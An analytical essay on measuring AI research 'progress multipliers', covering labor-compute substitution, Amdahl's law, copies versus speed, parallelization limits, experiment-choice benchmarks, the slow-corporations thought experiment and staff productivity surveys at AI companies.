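Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the matter either. They had no data on research compute, so they assumed that every company spent one third as much on it as on training compute every year, a ratio taken from a press report on OpenAI in 2024. They use this ratio to measure the supply of near-frontier experiments, so their assumption implies that the supply never changed, and they warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, have since cited an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and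 development compute in 2024. Research would then have used about nine times as much compute as final training, instead of a third as much. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate wouldn't be affected, but the true ratio has probably changed over time.

Whitfill and Wu report that their results hold up under several checks, such as leaving out 2024 or using DeepMind alone. But one check is less reassuring than they suggest, because calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). That is slightly on the complements side, and close enough to 1 that the Cobb-Douglas formula would fit. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

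Researchers' own impressions provide a little more evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. The median answers were that ten times the compute would make their work 1.18 times as fast, and that a tenth of the compute would slow it to 0.6 of its present pace. If compute had a fixed exponent, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula, a tenth of the compute would slow their work to 1/1.18, or about 0.85, of its present pace. The researchers expected to lose far more from a cut than they would gain from an increase, as happens when inputs are complements.

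Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjusted the answers because they guessed that researchers at frontier companies depend more on compute. They estimated that cutting compute to a thirtieth would leave 22 percent of the present pace. Staff who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own work, so the company would run at 30 × 0.22, or about 6.6 times its normal pace. Redwood Research's formula gives 6.5 for the same case. Both figures are guesses, and neither is based on measurements from a frontier company.

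Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize. Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways companies could improve on them. A company could randomly vary how much labor and compute its teams get and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but using AI labor in place of people could reduce the cost. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

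The survey would help determine the exponents but do little to determine the elasticity. For twice the labor, the correct answer is 1.46 with an elasticity of 1 and 1.38 with an elasticity of 0.5, and no manager can judge progress that finely. A question about ten times the labor would separate the two cases much better, at 3.5 against 2.0, but managers would have to imagine a company they have never seen. Doubling the number of researchers is also a parallel acceleration, so the answers would need another conversion before they fit the formula. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still listed experiment compute as a possible strong complement to research labor, and left such a bottleneck out of its own model.

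### Amdahl's law and better experiments

Some critics argue for a low cap using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, rather than economics. Under this law, speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. If a task that AI can't speed up takes 10 percent of researchers' time, research can become at most ten times as fast, however quickly everything else happens. If the task takes half their time, research can become at most twice as fast.

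The CES function with an elasticity of 0.5 gives exactly the same result as Amdahl's law for a process in which labor takes 55 percent of the time and waiting for compute takes the other 45 percent. Someone who treats research as a fixed sequence of tasks is therefore assuming a low elasticity, perhaps without noticing.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to write code about 100 times as fast as people do, but they forecast a progress multiplier of only 5 because people would still wait for experiments and discuss what to try next. Under a strict reading of Amdahl's law, even a multiplier of 5 would require coding to take up about 80 percent of the research process. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach 5 with a smaller share because fast coding also helps a laboratory use its chips better. Its researchers can check each experiment for bugs before it starts, stop a failing one early, and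 give the most important project all the compute for a while, because the code for its next experiment is ready as soon as the last one ends.

Their main reply is that AI could also choose better experiments, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the work gets faster but otherwise stays the same. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half implementing them, and AI takes over only the choosing. If it chooses instantly and as well as people do, the company runs twice as many experiments, which is the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law. If its choices also make each experiment yield three times as much progress, research is six times as fast.

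The arithmetic is correct, so a fixed share of human work does not put a fixed cap on the multiplier. Choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding compute. If a company learns 3.25 times as much from every experiment, it is as if it had 3.25 times as many chips, and the cap from the CES function rises from 2.2 to about 7.2. The 3.25 figure is the gap in research taste between a company's best and median researchers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, which had only eight respondents.

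The reply works only to the extent that AI chooses better experiments than people do, and for now that advantage looks modest. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves say that AI helps more with coding than with choosing experiments, because code is easier to check and so easier to train on. Cunningham and colleagues do report signs of improvement. In a comparison by Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. But a win rate does not show how much better the winning decisions were. An AI that is slightly better in most cases could have the same win rate as one that occasionally finds something far more valuable, and only the second would raise the multiplier much.

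Good choices also depend on what small experiments can reveal. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a crux of the debate is whether algorithmic improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, an AI with good judgment can test many ideas with little compute and scale up only the best. If the most important improvements appear only at large scale, it has to choose among a few compute-intensive experiments with little evidence to go on. Choosing well then matters even more, but the AI also has fewer results to learn from.

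## What the number hides about speed, copies and quality

Companies with very different AI workforces can have the same progress multiplier. For example, three companies could each have a multiplier of 3. The first company's AI researchers are as skilled as its human staff but work faster. The second company's AI researchers have human speed and skill, but there are many more of them. The third company's AI researchers work at human speed and in ordinary numbers, but they choose better experiments.

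The table shows how large each change has to be, using the formula in which progress grows with the 0.55 power of research labor.

| Company | What changes | Change needed for a multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Speed of each researcher | 7.4 times human speed |
| Crowded | Number of researchers | 54 times as many if the value of a staff grows with the square root of its size, and about 780 times if it grows with the 0.3 power |
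| Selective | Value of each experiment | 3 times as much progress per experiment |

These numbers are illustrative. The labor exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and the required speed would be 4.8 with an exponent of 0.7 and 39 with an exponent of 0.3. Real AI workforces also combine the three kinds of improvement. A workforce that makes experiments 1.5 times as valuable, works twice as fast and has three times as many copies would also give a multiplier of about 3. *AI 2027* gives separate figures for the speed and number of copies of its future coding system, 30 times each, but most quoted multipliers come without such a breakdown.

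### How many copies replace a faster researcher?

To compare copies with speed, forecasters raise the size of the staff to a power below 1. The result is the serial-equivalent labor, or how many times faster the original staff would have to work to be as useful as the larger staff. The AI Futures Project uses a power of about 0.5, the square-root rule in the table above. Kwa's range is much lower, roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

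| Power applied to headcount | Copies needed to match 7.4 times the speed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 780 |
| 0.1 | 470 million |

At the low end of Kwa's range, adding copies alone could never produce a multiplier of 3. Forecasters can therefore agree that a company has 50 AI researchers for every human one but still differ widely on its multiplier, because they assume different values for this power. Nobody has measured the power for AI researchers, and the evidence from human researchers may not apply to them.

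Copies are worth less than speed partly because of duplicated work and coordination, and partly because many experiments have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose answering a question takes four experiments in a row, and each has ten possible results, which determine what to try next. A company with enough copies and chips could prepare and run every possible follow-up in advance, but that would take 1,111 experiments instead of four. Fast researchers run the four in order and spend less time between them. They still have to wait for each experiment to finish, so the sequence limits them too, though less severely.

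### Trammell's limit on parallel research

The powers in the table all imply that more copies always help, if only a little, which may be wrong. Trammell (2026), who heads economics research at Epoch AI, argues against this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell points out that in standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are, so with enough researchers progress could be arbitrarily fast.

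His counterexample is a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. No number of today's engineers using today's tools could double it within ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A simulator accurate enough for parallel testing would let the factory use more engineers at once, but someone has to develop it first.

Trammell therefore adds another input to the usual model, parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Effective research input is then determined by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them at the same time. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more compute.

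This puts a ceiling on the crowded company's multiplier. Suppose its present tools let it make good use of up to 30 researchers for each one it had before. Under the square-root rule, its serial-equivalent labor peaks at about 5.5 and its multiplier at about 2.5. Adding more copies can't raise the multiplier to 3 until the tools improve. The fast company avoids the coordination part of this ceiling because its staff is no larger than before.

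Trammell is mainly interested in what happens after AI takes over all AI research, when better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the usual models hold and the feedback loop can be explosive.
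- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A high multiplier soon after automation is compatible with all three cases, so it doesn't show which one a company is in.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, so a low power such as 0.3 would be too pessimistic at first. But copies of one model share its biases. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He thinks developers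 should eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, though today's are much less diverse.

The argument that a ceiling exists is convincing, because no staff can do sequential work all at once. But it doesn't settle how high the ceiling is, which matters more for multipliers. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied this question, and he doesn't claim that the ceiling will delay an intelligence explosion. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The results would show when additional agents mostly duplicate work. Varying the agents' speed as well could show how many copies it takes to match one faster agent, which forecasters now have to assume.

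### What better experiments are worth

The selective company's figure in the first table depends on how much of its research output better choices improve. In the AI Futures Project's model, research taste multiplies everything the laboratory's experiments and staff produce, so tripling taste triples progress.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It measures how much compute an AI model needs to match a human expert's result on a research problem. A model that needs half as much has a compute multiplier of 2, which is equivalent to doubling the compute available for experiments. Compute has an exponent of only 0.45 in the conversion formula, so under this definition the selective company would need a compute multiplier of about 11.5 to reach a progress multiplier of 3.

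TasteVal tries to separate choosing experiments from carrying them out. The model under test reads the problem, proposes an experiment, studies the result and proposes the next one. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and carries out the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip, with at most 40 hours of chip time per run. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits. The baseline for each of the eight problems is the best human attempt.

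The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This gives a progress multiplier of about 1.45 if the gain is treated as extra chips, or 2.3 if it is applied to all research. The lower figure is probably too low, because a researcher who needs fewer experiments also spends less time coding and analyzing them. The higher figure applies the gain even to work that experiment choice doesn't affect.

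Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that their measure concerns compute used in sequence. A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the same score in half the time on the same chip, but it might not do so in the original time on half as many chips. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments per round. The multiplier could be quite different for laboratories that run many experiments at once.

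Even a perfect measurement of experiment choice would cover only part of research quality. The benchmark gives every model a problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can pick problems worth solving. Every problem also comes with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems the drop was not statistically significant, and the human baseline still came from runs with the score available. They also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Most of the stronger ones combined existing methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. An AI could therefore be better than experts at improving a known recipe but contribute little to finding new ones.

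### The slow corporations

Some researchers doubt that AI researchers would speed up progress much, even if they were very fast and numerous, because experiments would still have to share the same chips. Ryan Greenblatt and Lifland respond in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* with a thought experiment, mostly Greenblatt's work. They ask the doubters to imagine a company whose staff are much slower than today's and to say how much worse it would do.

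| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier AI company | Similar to today's companies after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

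NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. SlowCorp has the same total compute but a smaller staff with no outstanding researchers. It has only a week to work, as if everyone worked at one-fiftieth the speed. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. The comparison excludes any advantage AutomatedCorp would have from running a single experiment for many years, because a real company with fast AI researchers would not have that time.

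Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If so, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also speed up progress at least tenfold, because it is a similar step in the other direction. His best guess is a 20-fold speedup. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why losing speed would affect progress so much more than gaining it.

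Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage in labor comes from speed. Greenblatt and Lifland raise its 50-fold increase in headcount to an assumed power of only about 0.3, which makes it equivalent to working about 3.2 times as fast. The speedup itself counts as a factor of 50. For SlowCorp's much smaller drop in headcount, they use a power of 0.7.

With these powers, and ignoring differences in quality, each step multiplies labor by roughly 150 to 160. The conversion formula then makes NormalCorp about 16 times as fast as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 16 times as fast as NormalCorp. This is in line with Greenblatt's guesses, though Redwood Research doesn't trust the formula for labor gains this large. If labor and compute are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, NormalCorp is about 85 times as fast as SlowCorp, but AutomatedCorp is only 2.2 times as fast as NormalCorp.

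The skeptical position is therefore consistent, but it requires human researchers to be close to the point at which extra labor stops helping. Greenblatt and Lifland find this suspicious. They imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people and have only median researchers. The aliens could use the same thought experiment to conclude that they were already at that point. They would be wrong, because human researchers would do much better with the same chips.

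However, companies might be near that point because they choose how much to spend on staff and chips, and should stop adding either when the other becomes the better purchase. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but a hundred times as much water hardly improves it. They doubt that this matters much in AI research, since companies can't simply pay for researchers who think 50 times as fast. They add that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without any sign that one input becomes useless outside a narrow range.

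One commenter on *Slow corporations* objected to that last argument. The commenter wrote that the skeptics' proposed limit is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown along with compute. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate uses this quantity. If researchers had gained all those chips but could never run an experiment larger than those of 2012, additional compute would probably have stopped helping. The history of compute is therefore weak evidence of what happens when labor increases and the supply of large experiments stays fixed.

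Greenblatt replied that this would require small experiments to be nearly useless as a guide to large models, which he found somewhat implausible. A company could also aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that scale. He estimated that AutomatedCorp might train with 1,000 times less compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, it would make up the loss in less than three months if ideas didn't run out. The commenter accepted that this might work, but doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 would have let researchers develop tool use or reasoning models.

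The objection weakens the thought experiment considerably. SlowCorp makes it hard to believe that speed and headcount are unimportant in general, but it can't show that today's companies are short of labor rather than large experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that experiments varying the amount of labor could settle the matter. Until someone runs them, the figure of 20 is one person's guess, though a useful one because skeptics then have to say where they think the returns to labor end.

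### What the three companies would do differently

Suppose a company moves half of its experiment chips to serving customers. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1, as the conversion formula assumes, all three companies slow down equally. If the elasticity is below 1, they slow down by different amounts. The table shows each company's pace relative to human researchers who still have all the chips. It treats better experiment choice as a gain that applies to all research.

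| Experiment compute left | Elasticity 1: all three companies | Elasticity 0.71: fast or crowded company | Elasticity 0.71: selective company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Half | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| One tenth | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The fast and crowded companies lose more because they already have more labor than their chips can support. With an elasticity of 0.71, they also need more labor to reach a multiplier of 3, either 13.5 times the speed or about 180 times the copies. With an elasticity of 0.5, only the selective company could reach 3, because even unlimited labor would give the others a multiplier of only 2.2. In practice, abundant labor might soften the loss, because the company could turn to research that needs less compute, as the researchers Forethought interviewed suggested.

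The formula treats the fast and crowded companies alike once it has converted copies into speed, but the crowded company needs far more chips to run its researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that one future AI researcher at human speed would take up a fifth of an H100. If copies count with a power of 0.3, the crowded company needs 780 copies for each former employee, or 156 chips. That would be about 6% of NormalCorp's 2,500 chips per employee. If the number of chips were cut to one tenth, the copies would take up more than half of the remaining 250. The fast company's researchers would need about 1.5 chips for each former employee.

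Two companies with a multiplier of 3 this year could also have quite different multipliers later, depending on whether their AI is improving in efficiency or capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes efficiency, which lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, from capability, which raises the ceiling on what automated research can do. In its model, if only efficiency improves, humans eventually become the limiting factor, because the set of tasks only they can do shrinks too slowly. If only capability improves, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, which can't sustain exponential growth.

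The companies also need different amounts of human review. Suppose each company had 1,000 researchers before it used AI. Suppose also that each researcher, human or AI, produces one piece of work a week that a person ought to check, and that each check takes an hour. The selective company then needs 25 full-time reviewers, and the fast company needs about 185. The crowded company, under the square-root rule, needs about 1,350, which is more than its former staff. If it keeps only 100 reviewers, people will check about 7 percent of the work.

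The fast company has a problem with delay as well as volume. If a reviewer takes a working day to approve an experiment, an AI researcher who needs the approval loses more than seven days of its own working time. The company will be under pressure to drop approvals altogether, even if it has enough reviewers.

The selective company has the fewest pieces of work to check, but its reviewers have to judge choices that may be better than their own. They can at least check whether the evidence supports the AI's conclusions. In Jaffe and Sherburn's transcripts, the strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the humans typically changed one thing at a time.

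## Why the same model gives different multipliers

The same AI model can give very different progress multipliers at two companies in the same month, or at one company a year apart. Besides the model, the multiplier depends on how many people a company employs, how many chips it has and how it divides them, what its researchers work on, and how far they have adapted to working with AI.

### Two laboratories with the same AI labor

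Suppose a laboratory with 200 researchers and another with 2,000 start using the same model. Each runs enough copies to add the labor of 2,000 new employees.

| | Smaller laboratory | Larger laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 200 | 2,000 |
| AI labor, in human researchers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Parallel labor acceleration | 11 | 2 |
| Serial labor acceleration | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Progress multiplier | 1.9 | 1.2 |

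The serial figures use the square-root rule for headcount, and the multipliers use Redwood Research's labor exponent of 0.55. If the headcount exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the multipliers are 1.5 and 1.1. With either headcount exponent, the AI helps the smaller laboratory more because it had fewer people to begin with.

The table ignores the chips that run the AI. Suppose the AI labor uses 5 percent of the larger laboratory's research compute, and the smaller laboratory has a tenth as many chips. The same AI labor then uses half of the smaller laboratory's compute, leaving half for experiments. The smaller laboratory's multiplier falls to 1.4, while the larger laboratory's stays at about 1.2. The smaller laboratory still has the higher multiplier, although by the same formula it makes less than a quarter as much progress per week as the larger one.

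### Chips for AI researchers and chips for experiments

The AI Futures Project notes that earlier takeoff models, including Davidson's, treated experiment compute and automation compute (the chips that run AI researchers) as separate inputs. A company has to divide its chips between the two, and the split affects the multiplier. The next table shows what happens if the larger laboratory keeps increasing the share it uses to run AI researchers. Each additional percent of its research compute adds AI labor equivalent to 400 people.

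| Share of research compute that runs AI | AI labor, in human researchers | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2,000 | 1.18 |
| 15 percent | 6,000 | 1.36 |
| 35 percent | 14,000 | 1.46 |
| 60 percent | 24,000 | 1.34 |
| 80 percent | 32,000 | 1.06 |

The model and the laboratory are the same in every row, but the multiplier rises from 1.18 to 1.46 and then falls almost to 1, when too few chips remain to test the AI researchers' ideas. The same figures apply to the smaller laboratory, because it has as many chips per human researcher. It had a higher multiplier in the worked example because it used half its compute for AI, while the larger laboratory used 5 percent.

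Laboratories also differ in how much experiment compute they have per researcher. The table shows how the multiplier varies with this amount, assuming an AI makes everyone on staff four times as fast and uses a negligible number of chips. In each case, the human-only baseline has the same chips as the laboratory with AI.

| Experiment compute per researcher | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.5 |
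|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a typical laboratory's | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Typical | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Ten times a typical laboratory's | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1, the multiplier is the same everywhere, so an estimate from one laboratory would apply to the others. If it is lower, a laboratory already short of chips gains little from faster staff. If it is 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, the laboratory with few chips would have a multiplier of 3.4 and the one with many would have 1.5, because fast staff could make up for the missing chips. Their other estimate is close to zero, so the available data don't show which kind of laboratory benefits more.

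A company can also move up or down this table over time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) divides human labor by the share of the work that AI has not taken over, so labor doubles once AI does half the work. Fast automation then reduces compute per unit of labor. But when METR applies diminishing returns to both, compute grows relative to labor. Whether chips become scarcer as a company automates therefore depends partly on how much an additional copy of the AI contributes.

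### The kind of work and how people do it

AI helps with some research tasks much more than others, so the multiplier depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose AI makes coding eight times as productive and does nothing for other work. Using Kwa's formula for combining coding with other work, and the 0.55 exponent, the multiplier is 1.4 if researchers used to spend 30 percent of their time coding, 1.8 if they spent 50 percent, and 2.2 if they spent 70 percent. Kwa assumes 50 percent, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and says that a more thorough analysis should vary this share.

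Kwa expects AI to speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, by 13.8 times and 2.4 times in one of his scenarios. In that scenario, a team that mostly builds internal tools would gain far more than a team that maintains the code for large training runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, describes the company's acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", so a group that works mainly on theory should expect less from the same model. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's estimate of serial labor acceleration would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

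Even colleagues with the same tool can get very different results. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used the coding tool Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Some of this spread may come from errors in the model's estimates or from differences in the tasks people gave to the AI, and none of the figures cover work done without it. Still, one enthusiastic user's figure is a poor guide to a whole laboratory.

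A laboratory also needs time to reorganize around a new model. Some developers now run several agents at once, and METR (2026) found that it could no longer reliably measure how long such developers spent on each task. Developers who still use one agent and read all its code may gain much less from the same model. If half the staff become four times as fast and the other half don't change, the average speedup is 2.5 and the multiplier is about 1.7, compared with 2.1 if everyone becomes four times as fast.

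### The date and the credit

A survey of engineers and researchers by METR (2026) gives some idea of how quickly such figures go out of date. Asked in the same words about each date, respondents estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. These are self-reports, and respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory. It is also unclear from the answers how much of the change came from better models rather than from people learning to use them. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, so the figure depends on the organization as well as the date.

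The same survey shows that a company could truthfully report different multipliers for the same staff in the same month, depending on which AI it counts. Suppose, generously, that the answers accurately measure serial labor acceleration. All AI tools together would then give a multiplier of about 1.46 in March 2026. Acceleration has grown by a factor of 2 / 1.3, or 1.54, since March 2025, so a year of new models and better habits would account for a multiplier of only 1.27. The newest model alone would account for even less, because without it people would go back to the previous one.

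There is also a delay between using a model and seeing the benefits in later models, so the progress visible at a given date comes partly from older AI.

### One fictional laboratory for every company

Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid most of this variation with their baseline rule, which evaluates every company's AI as if it were used in a laboratory with OpenBrain's projected staff and compute.

Whether a model meets their milestones also depends on the company running it. To count as a superhuman coder, a model must be efficient enough for the company to run 30 agents per human researcher on 5 percent of its compute. They chose 5 percent because it is roughly the share they expect companies to use for AI researchers at that point. They project that OpenBrain will have compute equal to about 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2027. By their estimate, 5 percent of that could run 50,000 agents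 at 30 times the speed of the best humans, or about 30 for each of roughly 1,700 researchers. A company with the same staff and a tenth of the chips could run only 5,000, or about three per researcher, so the same model would be a superhuman coder at OpenBrain but not at the other company.

The rule keeps multipliers stable and comparable, and Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "the least bad solution" they have found, but the result can be far from any actual company's multiplier. In the worked example, a rule based on the larger laboratory would assign the model a multiplier of 1.2 everywhere, although the smaller laboratory's multiplier is 1.9, or 1.4 after allowing for the chips the model uses. The figure is also hard to check because OpenBrain is fictional, so surveys and output records always come from companies with different staff and chips. Using them to test the forecast requires first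 estimating what the same AI would do at OpenBrain, and that estimate depends on the disputed exponents.

### Naming models by the acceleration they give

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt (2024) instead puts the conditions into the definition of a capability level. A model is a "3x AI" if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run three times as fast. The company may spend as much on running the AI as it does on salaries, and it has about six months to integrate the AI and use it widely, without improving the model through further fine-tuning. The comparison is with the AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023.

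These conditions remove several causes of variation. In the worked example, if both laboratories pay similar salaries, the smaller one can buy only a tenth as much AI labor as the larger one, so both have the same parallel labor acceleration.

Greenblatt uses labor rather than progress because people disagree about how much limited compute holds research back and how much of AI progress comes from software. He guesses that a 10x AI would make overall AI progress 3.2 times as fast, but the figure is 4.6 with no compute bottleneck and 2.8 if the bottleneck halves the gain. Redwood Research's later formula gives 2.7. The same models count as 10x AIs under all of these estimates. He expects a 3x AI to seem about as smart as a fairly junior engineer and a 10x AI to match a median engineer at a top AI company. He thinks both could be identified more objectively by their effect on labor than by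 how smart they seem.

Greenblatt acknowledges that some outside factors still affect the multiplier, including the price of running a model. Suppose a company spends as much on running a model as on salaries, and this buys AI labor equal to that of its existing staff. Under the square-root rule, the serial labor acceleration is 1.4. If running the same model later becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget buys ten times the AI labor and the acceleration rises to 3.3, even though the model hasn't changed. Greenblatt had a related difficulty defining the next level, AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. He first required it to be twice as cheap as the experts, but once such AI exists, wages should fall and compute prices should rise until employers hardly care which they use. He also thinks labor acceleration becomes a less useful measure after AI makes human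 labor obsolete.

One commenter noted that developers use earlier models to generate training data and grade answers when they train reasoning models, and that the method might not work at all without those models. Doubling the speed of the staff might not make up for losing them. If so, an ordinary model such as GPT-4.1 might already have been more than a 2x AI under the original definition, which is clearly not what the label should mean.

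Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and conceded that this makes the definition less precise. He offered a narrower alternative, the acceleration of research engineering alone, which controlled trials could in principle measure. But the commenter pointed out that this could have the opposite problem and exclude a model that is mediocre at engineers' usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training environments that it sets off very rapid progress. A later reply suggested adding a second test, under which a model would also qualify if overall AI progress became more than 1.5 times as fast. This would include such a model, but it would also bring back the dependence on compute that Greenblatt had wanted to avoid.

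### What "a 3x model" needs to add

Someone who calls a system "a 3x model" has to specify whether the 3 refers to labor, algorithmic progress or overall AI progress. They also have to describe the laboratory, including its number of researchers, its research compute, and the share of that compute that runs AI. They have to give the date and say roughly how long the staff have used the model and for what work. The comparison also has to be defined, including which AI tools the comparison laboratory may use and whether the figure covers only the newest model or every tool together.

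Companies hold most of this information, and outsiders can't work it out from capability tests. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have really automated. They propose other metrics, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital rather than labor. That share would show how heavily a company relies on chips, but not how it divides them between running AI researchers and running experiments.

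The larger laboratory in the worked example could state its multiplier usefully as "Six months after the newest model arrived, our 2,000 researchers do algorithmic research 1.2 times as fast with all our AI tools as they would with the same chips and no AI. Running the tools takes 5 percent of our research compute." An analyst could then calculate that a competitor with 200 researchers and a tenth of the chips would have a multiplier of 1.4 if it ran the same amount of AI labor, or 1.2 if it used 5 percent of its own research compute.

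## Estimating today's multiplier by asking researchers

The quickest way to estimate a company's present multiplier is to ask the people who work there. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked a handful of frontier researchers while preparing *AI 2027*. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. In one survey, it asked 132 engineers and researchers how they used its model Claude. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* dates that survey to August 2025 and gives the main result. Anthropic reports later surveys in system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, including the 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. METR surveyed a broader group, most of whom do not work at AI companies.

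The table gives every answer as a multiple, so a 50 percent gain appears as 1.5.

| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, November 2024 to March 2025 | 5 current or former frontier researchers | AI's effect on their company's algorithmic progress | 1.05–1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2 |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Their own productivity | 1.5 |
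| Anthropic, on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 employees | Productivity uplift | Mean 2.5, median 2, range 1.3 to 8 |
| Anthropic, on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 130 technical staff | Productivity uplift compared with no AI | Geometric mean about 4 |
| METR, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed, and value of their work | Median 3 for speed, 1.4 to 2 for value |

Only the *AI 2027* survey asked for a progress multiplier. The others asked people about their own work, so their results need converting. An uplift of 4 would mean a multiplier of only about 2.

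A few high answers can also raise the averages considerably. Without its highest answer, the mean of the Opus 4.6 survey falls from 2.5 to about 2.2. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root, so that very high answers count for less. For example, answers of 2, 4 and 8 have a geometric mean of 4 and an ordinary mean of 4.7. Dividing the Mythos Preview result of 4 by the Opus 4.6 result of 2.5 therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview is 1.6 times as useful, because the two surveys used different averages and very different numbers of people.

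### A question nobody can read

Anthropic says that it asked technical staff about the "productivity uplift" they experience from Mythos Preview, but it does not print the question. Ryan Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research essay on the figure, complains that readers can't tell what the employees were estimating or how long they thought about it. The employees may have estimated their own speedup on last week's tasks, or imagined everyone at the company working faster. Anthropic added that it takes the figure seriously and that the figure fits its own experience of the model, but this leaves open whether management believes the figure. Outsiders couldn't try the model because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners.

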